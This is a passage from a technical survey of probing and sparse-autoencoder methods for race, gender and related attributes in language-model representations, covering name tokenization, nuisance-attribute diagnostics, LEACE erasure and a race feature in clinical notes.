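Most of the evidence on weak representation comes from first names. *Low Frequency Names Exhibit Bias and Overfitting in Contextualizing Language Models* (Wolfe and Caliskan, 2021) counted names in reconstructions of older models' training data. In one collection, the median white male name appeared about 163,000 times and the median Black female name about 17,000 times. Wolfe and Caliskan put each name into the same 1,000 sentences and measured how much its vector changed. Rare names changed less, with a rank correlation between frequency and similarity across contexts as strong as −0.76. *Erratum to 2021.emnlp-main.41* (Wolfe, 2022) reported a coding bug behind a second result, the basis for the paper's claim of overfitting, which disappeared when the bug was corrected.

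Tokenizers also tend to split rare names into pieces. A tokenizer might keep "Emily" whole but split "Emilee" into "Emi" and "lee". Nayeem and Rafiei (2026), in *Who Gets a Token, and What Does It Carry?*, checked nearly half a million first names from Florida's voter register against 12 tokenizers. Among 7,469 relatively common names, at least one tokenizer kept 64.8% of white male names whole, but only 12.1% of Black female names. With frequency and length held constant, the odds of being kept whole were still only 0.42 times as high for Black-associated names as for white-associated names.

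To test whether splitting a name into several tokens affects a model's internal representations, Nayeem and Rafiei built 200 pairs of names. The names in each pair were similar in frequency and length and associated with the same race and gender. Three models kept one name in each pair as a single token and split the other into two or three. The researchers read the probabilities of adjectives such as "excellent" from a middle layer while the model assessed a person with each name. On held-out pairs, the probability of adjectives expressing promise, competence, trustworthiness or, in a medical setting, concern was 2.2 to 2.7 percentage points higher for single-token names.

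The average combines very different results. The effect was clear in Qwen3-4B, tiny in Llama-3.1-8B and reversed for lending in Ministral-3-3B. The design also doesn't prove that splitting causes the effect, because the names may differ in how often they appeared in training, which can't be determined from a voter register. Neither this study nor Wolfe and Caliskan's trained a probe for race or gender, so neither tested whether the group's direction is weaker, and names can have different vectors without that being the case.

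Rarity doesn't reliably predict how well a model handles an item. *On The Origin of Cultural Biases in Language Models* (2025) tested how well models answer questions about names, foods and other items in Arabic and English. Accuracy was low both for items that appeared fewer than ten times in the training data and for very frequent ones, and highest for those in between.

There is less evidence about non-binary people. *Do They Understand Them?* (2025) notes that tokenizers often split neopronouns (newer pronouns such as "xe") into fragments, and cites an older benchmark in which models used neopronouns correctly less than 10% of the time. That benchmark measured what older models wrote, so it doesn't show whether a direction for non-binary people exists. A word list of split neopronouns might also give a poor direction because of the tokenization, regardless of how the model represents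 non-binary people.

Groups defined by two attributes, such as Black women, are rarer than either attribute alone. It would be convenient if adding a "Black" direction to a "woman" direction gave the right result. Yan, Wu and Le (2026), in *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models*, tested something close to this with generated conversations that hinted at a user's race, gender or age. They subtracted the representation of a neutral version of each conversation from that of the version with hints, then fitted

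$$v_{\text{both}} \approx \alpha\, v_{\text{race}} + \beta\, v_{\text{gender}}$$

In Llama-3-8B, $\alpha$ averaged 0.84 and $\beta$ averaged 0.80, while exact addition would give 1 for both. Across five models and three pairs of attributes, the fit averaged 0.65, where 1 is perfect.

But this worked only when all three vectors came from the same scenario. With race and gender vectors from a different scenario, the fit dropped to 0.095. Most of the additive structure therefore seems to be specific to the conversation, so building a direction for Black women by adding two directions learned from other texts is less likely to work. The study covered only three racial groups and two genders, and its hints also changed what the conversations were about.

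Addition is more useful as a baseline for comparing scores. *LLM GerryMandering* (2026) criticises audits of model outputs that report a problem whenever a combined group fares worse than each of its attributes alone, because two separate effects can produce that result by adding up. The same applies to probes. If recall is 0.90 for white men and 0.80 for both Black men and white women, addition predicts 0.70 for Black women. A measured recall of 0.70 is bad for Black women, but it isn't evidence of a problem specific to the combination. A recall of 0.50 might be, if it were measured on enough texts. With only 20 texts, a measured recall of 0.70 is compatible with a true recall anywhere from 0.48 to 0.85.

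### What to report for each group

An average over groups hides these details, so each group should have its own entry. The template below uses an invented group with the numbers from the running example. Dropped groups should also have entries, with their counts and the reason for dropping them. For a combined group, the entry should also include the score predicted from its separate attributes.

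| What to report | Example |
|---|---|
| Group and labelling rule | Sikh; at least two of three raters ticked it |
| Groups merged into it | None |
| Share of the source texts | 1% |
| Training texts, positive and negative | 10 and 1,000 |
| Test texts, positive and negative | 20 and 1,000 |
| Different authors among the positives | 30 |
| Remedies used | Class weights; all negatives kept; no synthetic texts |
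| AUROC with 95% interval | 0.88 (0.81 to 0.95) |
| AUROC of a common group cut to the same number of training positives | 0.88 |
| How the cut-off was chosen | Cross-validation on the training texts, aiming for 90% recall |
| Recall with 95% interval | 18 of 20, or 0.90 (0.70 to 0.97) |
| False positive rate | 355 of 1,000, or 0.36 |
| Precision at the source's prevalence | 0.025 |
| Conclusion | No sign that the model represents this group worse than the common one; the flags are too unreliable to use as labels |

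## Checking that the direction does not track a correlated attribute

A direction with a high AUROC can still respond to a nuisance attribute, a property distinct from the target but correlated with it. In Klein's invented example, $T$ is the target, $N$ is the nuisance, and the scores $T$ and $T + \alpha N$ both reach an AUROC of 1.

When scores are noisy, a score contaminated by the nuisance attribute can have a higher AUROC than a clean one. Suppose $T$ and $N$ agree in 90% of texts, and each score includes normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 0.5. The score $T$ then has an AUROC of 0.92, while $T + 0.4N$ has 0.96, because the nuisance usually accompanies the target and so adding it moves the two classes further apart. A researcher who keeps the direction with the highest AUROC would therefore choose the one that also tracks the nuisance.

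### Holding one attribute fixed

Klein used three diagnostics to catch this. Two of them need only a nuisance label for each test text.

Nuisance dependence measures how well the score $s$ predicts the nuisance among texts with the same target label:

$$\frac{1}{2}\sum_{t \in \{0,1\}} \big|\,\text{AUROC}(s \to N \mid T = t) - 0.5\,\big|$$

It is 0 if the score contains no ranking information about the nuisance once the target is fixed, and 0.5 if the score separates the nuisance perfectly.

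The conflict AUROC measures how well the score predicts the target on texts where the target and nuisance attributes go against their usual correlation, such as biographies of male nurses and female surgeons. A probe that relies on that correlation will do worse on these texts.

The remaining diagnostic requires edited texts. An editor changes only the nuisance, and the researcher computes

$$\text{edit shift} = \frac{\text{average change in } s \text{ after the edit}}{\text{average } s \text{ with the target} - \text{average } s \text{ without it}}$$

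using texts in which target and nuisance are uncorrelated for the denominator. A shift of 1 means that editing the nuisance moves the score as far as changing the target would. The sign is positive if the score moves the way the training correlation predicts.

| | Score $T$ plus noise | Score $T + 0.4N$ plus noise |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC when $T$ and $N$ agree in 90% of texts | 0.92 | 0.96 |
| Nuisance dependence | 0 | 0.21 |
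| Conflict AUROC | 0.92 | 0.80 |
| Edit shift | 0 | 0.40 |

The edit shift is the most direct of the three. Female and male surgeons may have different specialties, so an occupation score could differ between them even if it does not respond to gender itself. Changing "he" to "she" in one biography keeps the specialty the same.

### How much equally accurate probes differ

Klein applied the diagnostics to mean-pooled representations from seven layers of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Gemma-2-9B-it. For each setting, Klein built 70 standard probes per model using difference of means, logistic regression with five penalty strengths, and partial least squares, which builds a direction from a few components related to the label. Klein fitted each probe on three samples of 2,000 texts, in which target and nuisance agreed 50%, 70% or 90% of the time.

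The last two columns give the edit shifts at 90% agreement for probes whose AUROC was statistically equivalent to the best probe's within a margin of 0.01.

| Texts | Target | Nuisance | Edits (share accepted) | Shift, Qwen | Shift, Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restaurant reviews | Opinion of the service | Opinion of the food | 210 (41%) | 0.54 to 0.83 | 0.25 to 0.63 |
| Biographies | Surgeon or nurse | Gender | 1,561 (93%) | 0.09 to 0.42 | 0.11 to 0.33 |
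| Product reviews | Negative opinion | Negation, such as "not" | 1,427 (58%) | 0.03 to 0.12 | 0.02 to 0.11 |
| Product reviews | Negative opinion | First person, such as "I" | 1,083 (68%) | 0.11 to 0.22 | 0.06 to 0.25 |

In the biographies, occupation is the target attribute and gender is the nuisance attribute. With Qwen, the best probe had an AUROC of 0.998 and 65 of the 70 probes were equivalent to it, but the largest edit shift among those 65 was more than four times the smallest. A probe's AUROC was not a useful predictor of its edit shift. The rank correlation between the two ranged from −0.61 to +0.38 across the four settings and two models.

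These results depend on the quality of the edits. People wrote the restaurant edits. For the biographies, a language model swapped pronouns, gendered nouns and first names. Two language models then judged each pair of texts without being told which was edited, and Klein kept a pair only if both judges found the target unchanged and the nuisance changed. For the product reviews, Klein checked the nuisance with a word list instead. To test the judges, Klein planted errors in 50 biographies at a time. No edit that also changed the occupation passed both judges, but 18% of those that left mixed gender cues did.

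Any edit might move a score a little, so Klein also made placebo edits, which replace neutral words with synonyms. Their median absolute shift was between 0.01 and 0.06. Most of the shifts in the biographies are well above this range, though a shift of 0.09 is not far above it.

An appendix reports results with toxicity as the target and mentions of Muslims or LGBTQ people as the nuisance. The judges accepted only 13% of the edits that swapped these groups for Christian or straight terms, because changing the group often changes the claim. For example, replacing "gay" with "straight" in a sentence about a baker who discriminated against a couple changes the accusation. The conflict AUROC, which doesn't require edits, was between 0.29 and 0.43 for the most accurate toxicity probes. These probes therefore tended to rank harmless comments about Muslims or LGBTQ people above toxic comments that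 mention neither.

### Breaking the correlation in the training data

In the product reviews, negation is naturally linked to negative opinions, appearing in 64% of negative reviews and 30% of positive ones, while first-person wording is about equally common in both (66% and 68%). When Klein made each of these nuisances agree with the target in 90% of the training texts, the median shift was 0.12 to 0.17 for first-person wording and only 0.05 to 0.06 for negation. So a probe can come to rely on something that has no natural connection with its target if the sample happens to connect them.

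When the nuisance and the target agree in 50% of examples, the nuisance no longer predicts the target. At that level of agreement, the most accurate probes' shifts stayed within 0.08 of zero for the biographies and for both kinds of product-review edit.

A decomposition in He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, shows why this works for the difference of means. Take gender as the target and nursing as the nuisance. Let $Z$ be 1 for women, $q$ the share of nurses, $\mu_1$ and $\mu_0$ the average representations of nurses and others, and $\rho_1$ and $\rho_0$ the shares of women among them. Then

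$$\text{Cov}(h, Z) = \underbrace{(1-q)\,c_0 + q\,c_1}_{\text{within occupations}} + \underbrace{q(1-q)(\rho_1-\rho_0)(\mu_1-\mu_0)}_{\text{through occupation}}$$

where $c_1$ and $c_0$ are the covariances with gender among nurses and among others. Dividing by $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the share of women, gives the difference of means. In the earlier two-number example, half of the women and a tenth of the men were nurses, and the difference of means was (1.2, 0.4). With equally many women and men, it splits into (0.81, 0) from within the occupations and (0.39, 0.40) through occupation. Balancing the data makes $\rho_1 - \rho_0$ zero, so only the first part remains.

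Decorrelated training lowered the best AUROC from 0.998 to 0.995 on the biographies. On the restaurant reviews, it lowered the AUROC from 0.966 to 0.924 for Qwen and from 0.979 to 0.960 for Gemma. These drops overstate how much detection of the attribute itself worsened, because Klein tested each probe on texts with the same correlation as its training data. Part of the higher AUROC came from detecting the nuisance, as in the invented example, where the contaminated score outperformed the clean one by 0.04.

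The bigger drawback may be lost data. In Klein's biographies, 85% of surgeons are men and 91% of nurses are women. Among 2,000 biographies of nurses, about 180 would be of men, so a set with equal numbers of all four combinations of gender and occupation would contain only 720 texts. Weighting the rare combinations more heavily keeps the other texts but adds no information about male nurses.

Decorrelation doesn't remove every effect. On the restaurant reviews, the median signed shift for Qwen fell to 0.07, but the median absolute shift was still 0.25. Food edits moved some scores up and others down, so the signed median understates their effect. The directions for food and service are also similar in these models, with cosines of 0.65 to 0.83, so it is hard to read one without the other.

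### Choosing probes by more than accuracy

A researcher who can't change the training data can still choose among the probes trained on it. Klein compared the usual method, choosing the probe with the highest AUROC on development texts, with choosing the one with the highest conflict AUROC. A further comparison included probes trained after removing the nuisance attribute from the representations. To remove it, Klein measured how the average representation differs between the two nuisance values within each target class, and projected these differences out.

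The edit shifts below are for Qwen and Gemma, at 90% agreement.

| Setting | Highest AUROC | Highest conflict AUROC | Highest conflict AUROC, with nuisance-removed probes included |
|---|---|---|---|
| Service, food | 0.69 / 0.41 | 0.54 / 0.26 | 0.34 / 0.11 |
| Occupation, gender | 0.22 / 0.24 | 0.13 / 0.14 | 0.03 / 0.02 |
| Opinion, negation | 0.04 / 0.04 | 0.04 / 0.03 | 0.00 / 0.00 |
| Opinion, first person | 0.17 / 0.10 | 0.11 / 0.08 | 0.07 / 0.04 |
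| Toxicity, group mentions | 0.43 / 0.31 | 0.33 / 0.20 | 0.15 / 0.11 |

In the four main settings, choosing the probe by conflict AUROC lowered the ordinary AUROC by at most 0.012 on average, and by at most 0.007 when the extra probes were available. For toxicity, it lowered the ordinary AUROC by about 0.035 with the extra probes, which is still worth accepting if the direction is meant to measure toxicity. Choosing the probe with the lowest nuisance dependence was less reliable and made the negation shift slightly larger.

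These tests cover only correlated attributes that someone has thought of and labelled. For example, a gender direction that passes the test for nursing could still respond to age.

### Running the test with gender as the target

To test a gender direction, the researcher swaps the roles of gender and occupation. The researcher fits the direction on biographies of women and men, then edits only the occupation, turning a surgeon into a nurse while keeping the name and pronouns the same. The edit shift is the average change in the gender score divided by the average gap between women and men. In the two-number example, the direction (1, 0) has an edit shift of 0.5 for nursing, and (1, −0.5) has a shift of zero. The conflict AUROC measures how often a female surgeon scores above a male nurse.

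Editing the occupation in a biography is harder than editing the gender. A surgeon's biography may mention operations, a fellowship and a specialty, all of which have to change. Synonym swaps would be too small a placebo for an edit this large. A fairer placebo would change the person's city and university but keep the occupation.

The test should also cover texts with and without explicit gender words. Jourdan and colleagues trained RoBERTa, a BERT-type model, to predict gender from biographies. Its accuracy was 99% on the full texts and 90% after they removed words such as "he" and "she". With pronouns present, the gap between women and men is likely to be wide, which makes any effect of occupation look small. Without them, the probe has to rely on weaker clues, such as occupation.

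Occupation alone can produce an impressive result. He and colleagues show that a yes-or-no nuisance predicts the target with an AUROC of

$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{|\beta|}{2}$$

where $\beta$ is the difference in how common the nuisance is between the two target groups. If a dataset has equally many surgeons and nurses with the gender shares given above, 86% of the women and 10% of the men are nurses. A "gender" score that reads nothing except occupation would then have an AUROC of 0.88.

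### Why a perfect clue doesn't keep other clues out

A probe for gender may use occupation even when the text makes the gender clear. Researchers already knew that a probe will use a correlated feature if this raises its accuracy. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) proved in *Probing Classifiers Are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* that a probe can do so even when the concept's own features give 100% accuracy and the representation stores the concept and the correlated feature in separate numbers.

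A probe can give weight to a nuisance attribute because training maximizes the gap between the classes, as logistic regression nearly does on separable data. The cases closest to the boundary determine that gap. If the nuisance attribute predicts the label for those cases, giving it some weight widens the gap.

In the following invented example, the first number encodes gender and the second is 1 for nurses and −1 for surgeons.

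| Text | Representation | Score along (1, 0) | Score along (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Female nurse, faint gender clue | (1, 1) | 1 | 2 |
| Female surgeon, clear gender clue | (3, −1) | 3 | 2 |
| Male surgeon, faint gender clue | (−1, −1) | −1 | −2 |
| Male nurse, clear gender clue | (−3, 1) | −3 | −2 |
| New text: female surgeon, faint gender clue | (1, −1) | 1 | 0 |

Both directions classify the first four texts correctly. When the two are scaled to the same length, (1, 0) separates women and men by 2 and (1, 1) separates them by 2.83, the widest possible gap. The probe therefore gives occupation as much weight as gender and can't classify the new text.

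If the four kinds of training text are equally common, half of the women and half of the men are nurses. Gender and occupation are then uncorrelated overall, but the probe still uses occupation because the two are correlated among the difficult texts. Balancing the counts therefore doesn't guarantee that a CAV will ignore occupation. The difference of means here is (4, 0), which has no occupation component. In the earlier nurse example, the difference of means included occupation and the logistic regression direction did not. Because neither method should be trusted by default, it is worth fitting both and comparing their edit shifts, which takes little compute.

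Kumar and colleagues tested a method that deletes a concept by repeatedly training a probe and removing the direction it finds. They applied it to task classifiers they had trained not to use the concept, so the deletion should not have affected their accuracy. But when the task and the concept were correlated, accuracy fell to the level of guessing on a test of whether two sentences contradict each other, and below 60% on two collections of tweets, where the concepts were the writer's gender and race. The probes had picked up task features, so the deletion removed those too.

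They also proposed a spuriousness score, which like the conflict AUROC uses the texts where target and nuisance disagree:

$$\psi = \left|\,1 - \frac{\text{accuracy of the probe on these texts}}{\text{accuracy of a clean probe on these texts}}\,\right|$$

A researcher trains the clean probe on texts with a single nuisance value, such as texts about nurses only, so that it can't use occupation to predict gender. If the original gender probe is right for 70% of male nurses and female surgeons and the clean probe is right for 90%, the score is (90 − 70)/90 = 0.22. Unlike the conflict AUROC, this score corrects for texts that are hard for any probe. However, a probe trained only on nurses may generalize poorly to surgeons, which would make the original probe look better than it is.

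### Tests that name no nuisance, from image models

In *Probing the Probes*, Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) checked whether probes relied on correlated features, without labelling those features. They trained probes for 148 kinds of object on activations from the image classifier ResNet50, using 50 pictures with the object and 50 without for each probe.

The hard-accuracy test replaced the background of each test picture with a random one that didn't contain the object. Accuracy fell from 82.9% to 55.1% for logistic regression and from 80.4% to 53.5% for the difference of means, where guessing scores 50%. Pasting in a background also makes a picture unusual in other ways, which may explain some of the drop. But the probes evidently got much of their accuracy from scenery, such as the pasture around a horse.

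In another test, they trained probes without any examples of the concept. For horses, for example, they collected pictures that the horse probe had wrongly flagged, trained a second probe on these as positive examples, and tested whether it could detect real horses. Averaged over all the objects, these second probes were right 74% of the time, compared with 81% for the ordinary probes. The two probes' directions for the same object had an average cosine of 0.62.

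The same procedure would work on text. A researcher could collect comments that a "Muslim" probe wrongly flags, train a new probe on them, and test how well it finds comments that do mention Muslims. If it does nearly as well as the original, the original may be detecting a correlated topic such as immigration or terrorism. The researcher would first need to check the flagged comments by hand, because raters miss some mentions of Muslims, and a new probe trained on those missed mentions would do well even if the original detects the right attribute.

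### Looking inside and outside the direction

The tests so far check what else affects a score. Naowarat, Tang and Goldwater (2026), in *A framework for analyzing concept representations in neural models*, also measure how much of the attribute lies outside the direction. They split the representation space into a concept subspace, which is a single direction when there are two genders, and everything outside it. They then train linear classifiers on each part to predict either the concept or another attribute, such as profession.

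| Measure | What the classifier predicts | Where | Good result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retention | Gender (accuracy) | Inside the gender subspace | As high as with the whole representation |
| Leakage | Gender (accuracy) | Outside it | No better than guessing |
| Purity | Profession (error rate) | Inside it | No better than guessing |
| Interference | Profession (error rate) | Outside it | As low as with the whole representation |

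"Leakage" here means information left outside the subspace, whereas for concept bottleneck models it meant task information getting into a concept score.

Naowarat and colleagues compared several ways of finding the subspace, including logistic regression and LEACE (least-squares concept erasure). *LEACE* (2023) introduced the latter as a way to change representations as little as possible while preventing every linear classifier from detecting a concept. For two groups it works as follows:

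1. Subtract the average representation $\mu$ of all texts.
2. Whiten the result, which means rescaling the space so that every direction has a variance of 1 and no two numbers are correlated.
3. Find the line along which the averages of the two groups differ in the whitened space, and take the part of each text's vector that lies along it.
4. Undo the whitening for that part.
5. Subtract it from the original representation.

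With $\Sigma$ for the covariance matrix of the representations and $P$ for the projection onto the line in step 3, this is

$$r(h) = h - \Sigma^{1/2} P\, \Sigma^{-1/2}(h - \mu)$$

Suppose the two numbers in a representation are uncorrelated, with variances of 4 and 1, and the group averages differ by (2, 1). Whitening halves the first number and leaves the second unchanged, so the difference becomes (1, 1). A text at (2, 0) from the overall average moves to (1, 0), and its component along (1, 1) is (0.5, 0.5). Undoing the whitening turns that component into (1, 0.5), and subtracting it from the original (2, 0) leaves the text at (1, −0.5). The same steps remove the difference between the group averages completely, because after whitening it lies entirely along (1, 1).

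Once the averages are equal, every linear score has the same average in both groups, so no linear classifier can achieve a lower expected loss than one that gives every text the same answer. Removing the direction (2, 1) by orthogonal projection would also equalise the averages, but it would change the representations by an average squared distance of 3.4, compared with 2.5 for LEACE. LEACE uses one vector, here (0.25, 0.5), to calculate how much to subtract, and subtracts along another, (2, 1). These correspond to the probe vector and the representation vector, which also differed in the two-number nurse example.

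### Gender and profession in BERT

Naowarat and colleagues tested these methods on biographies of people in 28 professions, representing each biography by the vector of BERT's classification token. They found the subspaces on one set of biographies, trained the classifiers on a second and tested them on a third. The figures below are percentages for the gender subspace. Their covariance method appears as the difference of means because it reduces to that with two groups.

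| Method | Retention | Leakage | Purity | Interference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best possible | 99.1 | 53.5 | 70.0 | 25.3 |
| Logistic regression | 99.3 | 98.7 | 70.0 | 25.5 |
| Difference of means | 99.1 | 58.6 | 70.0 | 26.5 |
| LEACE | 99.3 | 58.6 | 70.0 | 26.5 |
| Random direction | 60.3 | 99.1 | 70.0 | 25.3 |

Logistic regression and LEACE each found a direction from which a classifier can predict gender almost perfectly. Removing the LEACE direction left little linear information about gender, but removing the logistic regression direction still let a new classifier identify gender 98.7% of the time.

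LEACE's low leakage is weaker evidence than it looks. Klein left out measures of this kind because the result depends largely on whether the subspace contains the difference of class means. That is a property of the method and gives little information about what the score measures. The contaminated direction (1.2, 0.4) from the nurse example would also pass, since removing it equalises the averages of women and men too.

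Purity is supposed to detect the contamination, but it is unlikely to do so with a single direction. About 30% of the biographies are of professors, so always answering "professor" gives an error rate of 70.0%, the same figure as in every row. A gender score could be much higher for nurses than for surgeons without making "nurse" the best guess among 28 professions.

Testing the profession subspace for gender reveals the overlap between the two attributes. A classifier could identify gender with 86.5% accuracy from the profession subspace that logistic regression found, and with 73.4% accuracy from the one that LEACE found, compared with 53.5% for guessing. Removing LEACE's profession subspace also raised the error rate for gender from 0.9% to 15.1%. So gender and profession share directions in BERT, even though no test of the gender direction detected this. For a single direction, Klein's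 diagnostics on pairs of occupations are more informative than purity computed over all occupations.

LEACE's guarantee applies only to the texts used to fit it, which explains why its leakage was 58.6% rather than 53.5%. On versions of BERT fine-tuned to predict professions, the leakage was 68.5%. The guarantee also doesn't cover non-linear classifiers. After LEACE, small neural networks could still recover gender from the representations of biographies in the four language models that Jourdan and colleagues tested.

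### Several right answers to "where"

The leakage of 98.7% means that gender has no single location in BERT's vector, because it can be read from one direction alone and also from the rest of the space with that direction removed.

This happens when a model stores the same information more than once. Suppose two numbers both rise by 1 when a text is about a woman, with noise of 0.05 in the first and 0.1 in the second. The best linear classifier relies mostly on the first number and uses the direction (1, 0.25). The direction (−0.25, 1) is at right angles to this one, but texts about women still score 0.75 higher along it than texts about men. The noise along it is only about 0.1, so it also separates the two groups almost perfectly.

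Two researchers could therefore publish gender directions at right angles to each other and both be right that gender can be read from their direction. The two directions may differ in what else they track and in how well they transfer to other texts. A geometric claim about one, such as "gender is at right angles to occupation in this model", may be false for the other. For this reason, Naowarat and colleagues recommend drawing conclusions from a subspace only if it has high retention and low leakage.

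### Gender within each occupation

An attribute can still be readable when leakage across the whole collection is low. He and colleagues proved that if two attributes are correlated, the groups defined by one attribute can't have equal average representations both overall and within each value of the other attribute, unless the representations lose the linear information about that other attribute.

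The nurse example shows why. Suppose an occupation score is one point higher for nurses than for other people of the same gender. Half of the women and a tenth of the men are nurses, so the women's average should be 0.4 higher. LEACE makes the two averages equal. If nurses still score one point higher, each woman must now score 0.4 lower than a man in the same occupation. A probe trained on everyone can't detect gender, but one trained only on nurses can.

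He and colleagues found such remaining differences in images. They tested 85 pairs of attributes in photographs of faces, using four image models. In all four, attributes that LEACE had deleted were still detectable within the groups defined by the other attribute. They also deleted the presence of a chest tube from the representations of hospital X-rays. The tubes were still detectable among patients with the same diagnosis, although the deletion looked successful across the whole collection, where an attack did worse at finding the tubes than the diagnosis alone would have.

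To check for this, they compute the AUROC separately within each label and average the results, weighting each label by its number of positive–negative pairs. For biographies, this tests whether a probe can tell women from men among the nurses and, separately, among the surgeons. The separate values also matter, because a strong signal in a small occupation would barely change the average.

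## Searching sparse autoencoder features for race and gender

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) rewrites each representation as a few active features out of many. Researchers train it without labels, so it may help them find correlated attributes that nobody has thought to label. They look for features that respond to a group, then check what else those features respond to.

### How an SAE learns its features

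An SAE converts a representation $h$ into a long list of feature activations $f$, nearly all of them zero, and then tries to rebuild $h$ from that list. Leaving out details, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, write this as

$$f = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,h + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat h = W_{\text{dec}}\,f + b_{\text{dec}}$$

where $\sigma$ sets low values to zero. Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the direction of one feature, so the SAE rewrites $h$ as a constant plus a weighted sum of a few directions. Training minimises

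$$\lVert h - \hat h \rVert^2 + \lambda\, S(f)$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalises active features, for example by counting them. Some designs drop the penalty and keep only the $K$ largest activations.

The main objection to this approach is that an SAE may not have a feature for the group a researcher is looking for. Neither term in the training loss refers to race or gender, the number of features is limited, and training favours those that reduce the reconstruction error most.

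A stripped-down SAE with one feature and no penalty shows what can go wrong. Suppose concept A adds (1, 0) to a representation and appears in 3% of texts, while concept B adds (0, 1) and appears in 2%. If a share $p$ of texts contains both, the best direction $w$ of length one maximises

$$w^\top \begin{pmatrix} 0.03 & p \\ p & 0.02 \end{pmatrix} w$$

If the concepts never appear together, the best direction is (1, 0), and the SAE has no feature for B. If 1% of texts contain both, the best direction is proportional to (1, 0.62), and the feature activates about 62% as strongly on texts with B alone as on texts with A alone. A rare group may therefore have no feature, or it may share one with a concept that often appears with it.

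Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tested full-sized SAEs on artificial representations whose concepts they knew. They built 16,384 concepts into vectors of 768 numbers, made some of the concepts correlated, and trained SAEs with 4,096 features. At least three quarters of the concepts therefore couldn't have a feature of their own. They chose this setup because a real language model probably also has more concepts than its SAEs have features.

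They then scored each SAE feature as a detector of the concept closest to it. The best SAE design reached an average F1 of about 0.88, while logistic regression with labels reached 0.974 on the 4,096 most common concepts. The SAE average covers only concepts that a feature matched. Stronger correlations between concepts lowered F1 slightly. Because the data was built with every concept as a direction, non-linear encoding can't explain the failures.

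### How to search the features

An SAE produces a list of activations for every token, so a researcher first has to combine these lists into one for the whole text. A common choice is to take each feature's maximum across tokens, $z_j = \max_t f_j(h_t)$. This avoids the dilution caused by averaging, but a long text has more chances to activate a feature by accident.

The researcher then ranks the features. One way is to predict the group from all the $z_j$ with a logistic regression that penalises the sum of the absolute weights, which sets most weights to exactly zero. Another is to run a separate regression for each feature,

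$$z_{ij} = \alpha_j + \beta_j\,\text{group}_i + \gamma_j \cdot \text{controls}_i + \varepsilon_{ij}$$

where $i$ is the text, and rank the features by the size of $\beta_j$. The controls remove differences that other recorded variables, such as income, can explain.

The last step is to read the passages that activate the top features most strongly. With 16,000 features, about 800 would pass a 5% significance test by chance, so the researcher should also check the top features on new texts.

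### A race feature in clinical notes

In *Can SAEs Reveal and Mitigate Racial Biases of LLMs in Healthcare?*, Ahsan and Wallace (2025) searched for race in hospital discharge summaries. They used one summary for each adult patient recorded as Black or white. They left out other races because the samples were too small, so the search is untested on the groups with the fewest labels.

They passed activations from the middle layers of two Gemma-2 models, with 2 and 9 billion parameters, through SAEs with about 16,000 features. They then took each feature's maximum activation over tokens and fitted a sparse logistic regression to these values. In both models, the most predictive feature was one for African-American ethnicity. On its own, it predicted the patient's recorded race with an AUROC of 0.63 in the smaller model and 0.72 in the larger one.

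Only 4.3% of the notes state the patient's race, which suggests that the feature also responds to indirect clues. The strength of this evidence depends on how many of the patients were Black. A feature that activates on a share $m$ of Black patients' notes, and on no white patient's notes, has an AUROC of $0.5 + m/2$. If half of the patients were Black, at most 8.6% of their notes could state their race, and detecting only those statements would give an AUROC of at most 0.54. If a tenth were Black, up to 43% of their notes could state it, and the AUROC could reach 0.715, nearly enough to explain both results. Scoring the feature only on notes that don't mention race would show whether it responds to indirect clues.

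The passages that activate the feature are better evidence. In the smaller model, the feature activated on "Black" and "African-American" and on conditions more common among Black patients, such as gestational hypertension (high blood pressure in pregnancy). It also activated on mentions of cocaine use, incarceration, gunshot wounds and a fight with the police. Ahsan and Wallace found similar patterns in the larger Gemma and in gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight OpenAI model.

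This mixture may arise because the model associates Black patients with cocaine, or because the SAE merged two separate directions whose concepts appear together in its training text, as in the example with A and B. The models' outputs favour the first explanation, at least for cocaine. When prompted to invent a patient with a history of cocaine abuse, the smaller model made the patient Black 88% of the time.

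### Features with the wrong description

Researchers can search machine-written descriptions of SAE features on Neuronpedia, a website that catalogues them, without any labelled texts. But these descriptions are based on general text and can mislead in a specialised field. One feature described as "references to vehicle maintenance and repairs" responded to heart valve replacements in the clinical notes. Another, supposedly about highway development, responded to blood flow, probably because of the word "bypass".

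Ahsan and Wallace therefore had a language model write new descriptions. For each feature, they gave the model the ten clinical passages that activated the feature most and ten that didn't activate it. Even then, a manual check showed that one feature described as about Russian patients responded to any ethnicity.

Searching the new descriptions and removing false matches gave seven race-related features for the smaller model and nine for the larger one. But only one of the five most predictive features in each model was about race. A sparse regression tends to drop features that duplicate each other, so its top results aren't a complete list.

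The researchers also looked for a feature for white patients. In the middle layers, the candidate features responded to the word "white" in any context, including "white blood cell", and the researchers found usable ones only in later layers. So the objection about missing features can apply to a majority group too, perhaps because people mention whiteness less often.

In *Tracing Stereotypes from Representation to Output in Multilingual LLMs*, Tumurchuluun, Al Ghussin and colleagues (2026) provide evidence on gender and disability. They selected features of Llama-3.1-8B that responded differently to stereotyped answers than to other answers, such as "grandfather" and "grandson" in a question about who struggled with a phone. Of the 139 selected features with a Neuronpedia description, 123 matched the attribute they were selected for.

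The matching gender features covered pronouns, group nouns such as "women", and family roles. Those for disability covered autism, psychosis, depression and anxiety, and chronic illness. A researcher who wants one direction for women or for disabled people would have to combine several features. Most of the 1,741 selected features had no description, so the match rate covers only a small part of them. The study didn't include race.

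### Amplifying and removing the race feature

To see whether the race feature affects outputs, Ahsan and Wallace amplified it while the models read 500 accounts of hospital stays. If $z_{\max}$ is the largest activation of any feature and $r$ is the race feature, the new activation is

$$z'_r = z_r + \alpha\, z_{\max}$$

The models had to state the patient's race and then say whether the patient was at risk of becoming belligerent.

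| Model | Amplified feature | Change in "yes" answers | Answers that named that race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | Black | +51 points | 100% |
| Gemma-2-2B | White | −1 point | 80% |
| Gemma-2-9B | Black | +80 points | 78% |
| Gemma-2-9B | White | +9 points | 100% |

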